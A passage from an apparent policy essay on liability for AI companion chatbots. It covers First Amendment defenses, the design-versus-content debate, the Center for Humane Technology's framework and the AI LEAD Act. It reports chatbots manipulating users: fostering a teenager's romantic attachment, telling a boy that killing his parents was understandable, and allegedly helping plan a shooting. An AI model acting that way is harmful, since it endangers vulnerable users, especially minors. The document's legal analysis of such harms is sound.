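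In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, made what may be the most persuasive argument, that chatbot users have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever wrote it. If the First Amendment doesn't cover chatbot output, it wouldn't stop a government from ordering chatbots to recognize only two genders. Lessig's theory doesn't easily explain this case, because such an order would be censorship even if no human intended any particular answer about gender.

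Garcia's lawyers have a reply that doesn't depend on Lessig. They argued that even if the output is speech, the First Amendment doesn't protect the kind that harmed her son, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). The law already allows liability for some speech, such as defamation, and gives adults less freedom to send sexual material to children than to each other. A court could therefore protect chatbots' political answers and still let a parent sue over sexual messages to a 14-year-old. This suggests that Jain's "complete immunity" goes too far.

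In AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert writes that protecting chatbot output as speech would probably defeat most negligence claims unless the plaintiff could prove incitement. Incitement generally requires speech both intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A company that never knew a conversation was taking place would rarely meet that test.

Goldman also rejects the distinction between an app's design and its content. He argues that design is part of a developer's expression and that nobody can explain what is wrong with an app without discussing what it shows people. He adds that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them online. The Supreme Court weakened that last point in June 2025, a month after the ruling, when it upheld in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*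 a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify ages. The Court didn't decide whether a state could require the same of a chatbot.

### Is the defect in the words?

An exchange that Conway quotes makes Goldman's broader objection easier to judge. Setzer told the *Game of Thrones* character that he would keep living so they could be together again. The character asked him to stay loyal and added, "Don't entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women."

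Garcia's lawyers would probably have lost the product claim if they had told a jury that this sentence was the defect. A jealous line from a fictional queen is an expression within the app, and Conway excluded such expressions from the product claim. A novelist could publish the same line, and no court would call the book defective because a lonely reader was deeply affected by it.

They could instead have blamed the missing age check, or the lack of a setting to block romantic content. A jury could assess either without deciding whether the sentence was good or bad, and the company could fix either without removing the sentence for adults. Such a claim fits Conway's order well, but it is harder to connect to the injury. Garcia would have had to prove that the check or the setting would have kept her son out of such conversations, and that he would then have lived. Teenagers lie about their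 age online, but the complaint calls Setzer a "self-identified minor", which suggests that even a crude check might have caught him.

Carlton's theory is that the company made the product defective by training its model to foster attachment, and that the model's output is evidence of the defect. Goldman's objection is strongest here, because recognizing the defect requires reading the output, and fixing it requires changing what the model writes.

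Proof of intent could help the company. If its staff had deliberately written a jealous queen because jealousy makes for good drama, that would look like an author's choice, which the First Amendment protects. If they had trained the model on whatever kept people chatting, without caring what it wrote, the case would be closer to Barrett's example of an algorithm that gives users what it predicts they will like. Plaintiffs in a design defect case often don't need to prove intent, and they may do better by showing that the company optimized for engagement and ignored the results.

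### Later rulings

Since *Garcia*, courts in social media cases have often accepted the distinction between design and content. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms defectively and failed to warn parents and children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*. The trial court had repeatedly told jurors not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects. It rejected the First Amendment defense by separating liability for content from liability for design, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*.

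In April, the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 didn't bar the state's claims that Instagram's design addicts young people, according to Law360's *Mealey's Cyber Tech & E-Commerce* (2026). In August, a federal appeals court unanimously rejected Meta's and TikTok's claims of immunity under Section 230, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). But an Illinois ruling that Goldman cites, *Angelilli v. Activision*, held that calling the game platform Roblox "addictive" was another way of saying that its expression was engaging.

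These decisions help Carlton's side less than they might seem to. Conway took the distinction partly from a 2023 ruling on social media, so later courts that use it aren't necessarily following her. The distinction is also easier to apply to social media, where users make the videos and the company makes the feed that autoplays them, so a jury can blame the feed and ignore the videos. With a chatbot, the same model produces both the conversation and whatever is addictive about it.

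Two 2026 rulings on chatbots were decided on other questions. The April ruling in the Soelberg estate's suit concerned only whether that suit should give way to the state case. In July, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck's claim depends on treating the output as statements Google can be responsible for, so it fits poorly with the argument that chatbot output isn't speech. But it supports Carlton's broader position that companies should be responsible for what their models produce.

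Other judges are now considering the questions from *Garcia*. In the grouped San Francisco cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, a description that would defeat the product claims if the court accepted it, according to the National Law Review. In a Florida federal court, a widow is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has argued that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

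## The liability rules and design duties Carlton wants in law

Because product liability law varies by state, Carlton wants a national standard. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) proposed one in 2024 in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*. It has no byline, so it is better evidence of CHT's position than of Carlton's, but she argues for its two main ideas, a duty of care and product liability, when she speaks for herself.

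### Which systems the framework covers

CHT would apply its rules only to "inherently dangerous" AI. This category includes "dual-use foundation models", which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Congress could still use its definition. The category also includes smaller systems with certain high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, running critical infrastructure, controlling vehicles or influencing voters.

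Companionship is not on the list. ChatGPT might qualify anyway because of the size and abilities of the models behind it, but a companion app running on a smaller, less capable model probably wouldn't. Lawyers for the app's users could point to characters that pose as therapists, but the health care item concerns decisions about a person's access to care, which doesn't fit role-play well. The framework might therefore cover the product in *Raine* but not the one in *Garcia*.

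CHT could fix this by adding one line to the list. Its summary of the proposal in *Policy in Action* already drops the restriction, stating that AI "is, in fact, a product". The scope still matters because companies lobby over it. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that as states draft chatbot safety rules, tech companies including Google are seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

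### What a developer would owe

The framework treats the developer of a covered system as its manufacturer. A developer is anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies the system, while a deployer uses it or offers it to others. A startup that retrained another company's model to play a boyfriend would probably count as a developer, because CHT gives a developer's responsibilities to deployers who make material changes.

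Developers would owe users reasonable care in design and in warnings, including when people misuse the product in a foreseeable way, such as when a 13-year-old claims to be 18. After release, developers would still have to respond to any new danger that a prudent developer would have learned of, with an update, a recall or a notice to users. This continuing duty suits chatbots well because a chatbot company, unlike the maker of a space heater, can change its product for all users overnight.

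A warning would be inadequate if the danger was likely and serious enough to call for a better one, and the developer could have provided one. The jury would consider what the likely user already knew. A teenager may know that a character is software and still not expect to become attached to it. A warning might be more useful to parents like Garcia.

### The design test, applied to a companion app

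Under the framework, a design is unreasonably unsafe if P × L > B + U, where P is the probability of harm and L its severity, both judged at the time of release, B is the developer's burden of preventing the harm, and U is the usefulness that a safer design would have sacrificed. CHT doesn't ask juries to calculate anything. According to the law professor Catherine Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most US courts already use some version of this "risk-utility" test for design defects.

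The table compares a hypothetical companion app that has a million teenage users and no safeguards with two safer designs over one year. It values each death avoided at $10 million. All the numbers are invented.

| Safer design | Deaths avoided | Value of harm avoided | Developer's burden | Usefulness lost | Was the original design defective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a crisis and bring in help | 3 | $30 million | $4 million | $6 million | Yes, because 30 is more than 10 |
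| End open-ended chat for minors | 4 | $40 million | $2 million | $80 million | No, because 40 is less than 82 |

The ban saves more lives in this example but fails the test because most teenagers lose something they like. That wouldn't protect the company, because a claimant needs only one feasible alternative that passes. A sensible lawyer would therefore argue for crisis detection rather than the ban.

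The result depends heavily on the first column. If crisis detection prevented fewer than one death a year among the million users, it would fail too. Several dozen of every million US teenagers die by suicide each year, so a difference of one would be hard to detect in an ordinary study. Jurors would have to estimate that difference from chat logs and expert testimony.

In its article on *Raine*, the Center for Humane Technology proposes four changes that lawyers could offer as safer designs. One is to turn off human-like behavior by default. This would cost companies little, though a teenager could presumably turn it back on unless the company locked the setting. A company could also reply that its users want something that seems human, and one consideration in the framework is whether an alternative would still serve "the likely user's expected needs".

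Another proposal is to limit daily use, which the MIT and OpenAI trial supports only weakly. A limit in the app might also spare parents from enforcing one. A Texas mother who testified to the Senate as Jane Doe said her family already had screen time limits and parental controls. She said a Character.AI chatbot told her son that killing his parents would be an understandable response to those restrictions.

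CHT also wants chatbots to use their memory of past conversations to recognize a crisis, instead of showing a generic pop-up. This is probably its strongest proposal, because companies have already built the memory feature. Its last proposal is that chatbots end dangerous conversations, as they already refuse some requests for copyrighted material. Companies can therefore build a refusal, but refusing to reproduce a song carries little risk, while cutting off a suicidal teenager in the middle of the night might leave them with nobody. Under the framework, the jury would have to count any new harm the alternative design might cause, so this design would need a way to bring in a person.

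Character.AI went further than any of these. In October 2025 it announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime. That makes it hard to argue that such a restriction was technically impossible. But federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove that the earlier design was defective, though a court can admit it to show that the measure was feasible if the company disputes that. The ban also followed lawsuits, a Senate hearing and a new California law, so it is hard to say how much the threat of liability contributed.

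### The data sheet and the presumption

The framework also requires developers to act before anyone is hurt. Each would publish an "AI Data Sheet", modeled on the safety sheets for hazardous chemicals. It would describe the system's intended uses, training data and foreseeable risks, along with the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The sheet would form part of the terms and conditions, so few teenagers would read it, but lawyers would. Jain's team might have learned from such a sheet where Character.AI's training data came from.

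A person or a company could sue a developer for damages or a court order. The Attorney General could sue developers and deployers for civil penalties, and the Commerce Department could ask a court to enforce the testing and disclosure rules.

In return, a company that followed those rules would get a rebuttable presumption that it had acted reasonably, meaning the injured person could still prove otherwise. But the framework already requires claimants to prove their case, so it's unclear what the presumption adds. It would give companies much more protection only if courts demanded unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

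A bigger problem is that a company might meet CHT's testing standard without ever testing how its chatbot behaves over a month of intimate conversation with a lonely 14-year-old. The standard is the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which is general guidance for all kinds of AI. GPT-4o had weaker results in longer conversations, so short tests could miss problems.

### Innovation, negligence and contracts

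Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the Trump White House on AI, makes the best-developed case against relying on lawsuits. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he points out that many American innovations developed with some protection from liability, including Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media. Software makers have mostly avoided liability too, by disclaiming responsibility in their terms of service. He fears that lawsuits could bring the industry's dynamism to "a dramatic halt". He also dislikes the "casino dynamics" of litigation, in which a lucky few win large sums.

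In Mukherjee's summary, Carlton replies that liability lets companies innovate however they like, as long as they are accountable for foreseeable harm. She adds that many of AI's most promising uses, such as detecting disease early, don't need huge general-purpose models. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we must accept today's injuries to get future breakthroughs, but it doesn't address the problem of small companies that can't afford to defend a lawsuit, even one they would win.

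CHT's framework only partly helps such companies. It exempts small businesses that deploy AI but not those that develop it, so a five-person startup developing AI would have to do much the same testing and paperwork as Google. CHT thinks developers should bear most of the liability because they understand their systems best and can prevent harm most cheaply. This seems right for a companion app, since a teenager can't retrain the model. CHT also predicts that liability would create a market for auditing and monitoring tools, which might lower the cost over time, but it doesn't estimate either effect.

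Ball thinks doing nothing is the riskiest course for AI companies, because courts may impose liability anyway. As one compromise, he suggests a negligence rule that protects companies from suits if they meet industry best practices. The case for negligence is that a language model can produce something terrible despite good testing, and it may be unfair to punish a developer who did everything a reasonable one would do.

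CHT's proposal is closer to this than the phrase "product liability" suggests. Its design test is based on what was reasonable, and its presumption is a weaker version of Ball's safe harbor. Ball issued a correction noting that the usual modern approach to design defects resembles negligence. The main remaining difference is the focus of the lawsuit. Sharkey favors product liability because it concentrates on the product and not on the developer's "often-opaque practices". A family can show a jury the chat logs more easily than it can reconstruct what a company's safety team did.

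Ball's more original idea is to let AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its customer. This might work for the commercial users he has in mind, but it would protect teenagers poorly. Jane Doe testified that Character.AI forced her family into private arbitration under a contract that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. Ball would let lawmakers set minimum terms, but terms strong enough to prevent that would be much like the liability he wants to replace.

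Lawsuits are also slow. The Center for Humane Technology accepts this and writes that litigation "should not outright replace legislative efforts". Sharkey sees lawsuits as a bridge to regulation, because they force out information that regulators need. Suits over prescription drugs, for example, exposed dangers that regulators had missed. Suits over chatbots have been less effective at this so far. *Garcia* settled before trial, and Garcia told the Senate that she hadn't been allowed to read her son's last messages because Character.AI had called them confidential trade secrets.

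### The Senate hearing and the AI LEAD Act

At the Senate subcommittee hearing on September 16, 2025, Jane Doe asked for safety testing and independent certification before release, and for families to keep their right to go to court. Garcia compared the moment to earlier fights over tobacco and cars without seatbelts. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chair, had invited companies to the hearing, but they declined. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, he concluded that until they face juries, "they are not going to change their ways".

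The parents, not Carlton, made these arguments. CHT says its policy team briefs lawmakers on the framework. *Policy in Action* cites, as a sign of momentum, two witnesses who recommended liability at a 2024 Senate hearing, but it gives no evidence that either got the idea from CHT.

At the September hearing, Senator Dick Durbin previewed a bill to let victims sue AI companies, and he and Hawley introduced it on September 29 as the AI LEAD Act. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) called it "an important step forward" in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists twelve endorsers, including Jain's Tech Justice Law Project but not CHT.

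The bill is far broader than CHT's framework. Its definition of a product covers almost any software that uses algorithms to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include a small companion app. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists four claims against developers: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. Under strict liability, a company could lose a case even if it had been careful, so Ball's objection applies more strongly to the bill than to CHT's proposal.

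Companies could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, a rule aimed at clauses like the $100 cap. They also could not assume that a danger was obvious to a user under 18. Deployers would mostly be liable only if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Families would have four years to sue, and could sue over injuries from before the law passed. The National Law Review article says that covering these earlier injuries may be unfair to companies. It also expresses doubt that courts can easily identify a defect "at the time of sale" in a product that keeps learning. CHT's proposed duty to keep fixing dangers after release would partly solve that problem.

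CHT overstated the bill's effect when it wrote that the bill "will ensure that safety is a standard feature". According to the sponsors' own summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill doesn't prescribe any particular steps in development. The bill relies on the threat of lawsuits and doesn't include CHT's data sheet or CHT's presumption for companies that comply.

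The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could still give stronger protection. It would therefore partly solve the problem Carlton started from. Every family would have a federal claim, but families in some states would still have better claims than those in others. Congress also could not settle by statute whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

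The bill has not had a committee vote. BillTrack50 lists its last action as referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. According to PolicyRisk, Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026, which gives the bill some support from both parties and an independent.

### State laws and federal override

California moved faster with its chatbot law, SB 243. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill, and Pluribus News' *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots* quotes him as saying that children "cannot be used as guinea pigs". Garcia testified for it in July 2025, according to *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

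SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A family suing under this law can point to a missing protocol instead of having to persuade a jury that another design was better. But a company can meet every listed requirement and still train its characters to beg users not to leave.

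In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, and sent it to the governor, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). A Maryland bill is closer to Carlton's approach because it deals with chatbots through product liability and consumer protection law. Its supporters' fact sheet, *SB827*, opens with Setzer and Raine.

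States have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to Ambrose (2026) in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose warns of a patchwork of laws that is costly for companies to comply with, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to bans and age checks. Carlton also complains that the law varies by state, but she worries about families in states where it is weak. Parental controls may help many families, though Jane Doe's testimony suggests they can fail in the worst cases.

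Several federal drafts would reduce the variation by overriding state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would require AI companies to design safe products, Reuters reported (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft included a duty of care, which Carlton wants, but would also override state AI laws. Whether families would be better off depends on who could enforce the duty. If only the government could sue, parents might lose a state claim without gaining a federal one.

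Trahan followed in October with a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That could help people such as the Tumbler Ridge families, who never used the chatbot they blame.

Congress has made more progress on child safety. The House passed a package of online safety bills in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate committee later advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots, while several senators called the House package "toothless".

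President Trump, whose administration favors light regulation, could also veto any new law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this threat as a chance to steer the next Congress toward narrower rules. The AI LEAD Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Durbin is retiring then, so Hawley or another senator would have to reintroduce it.
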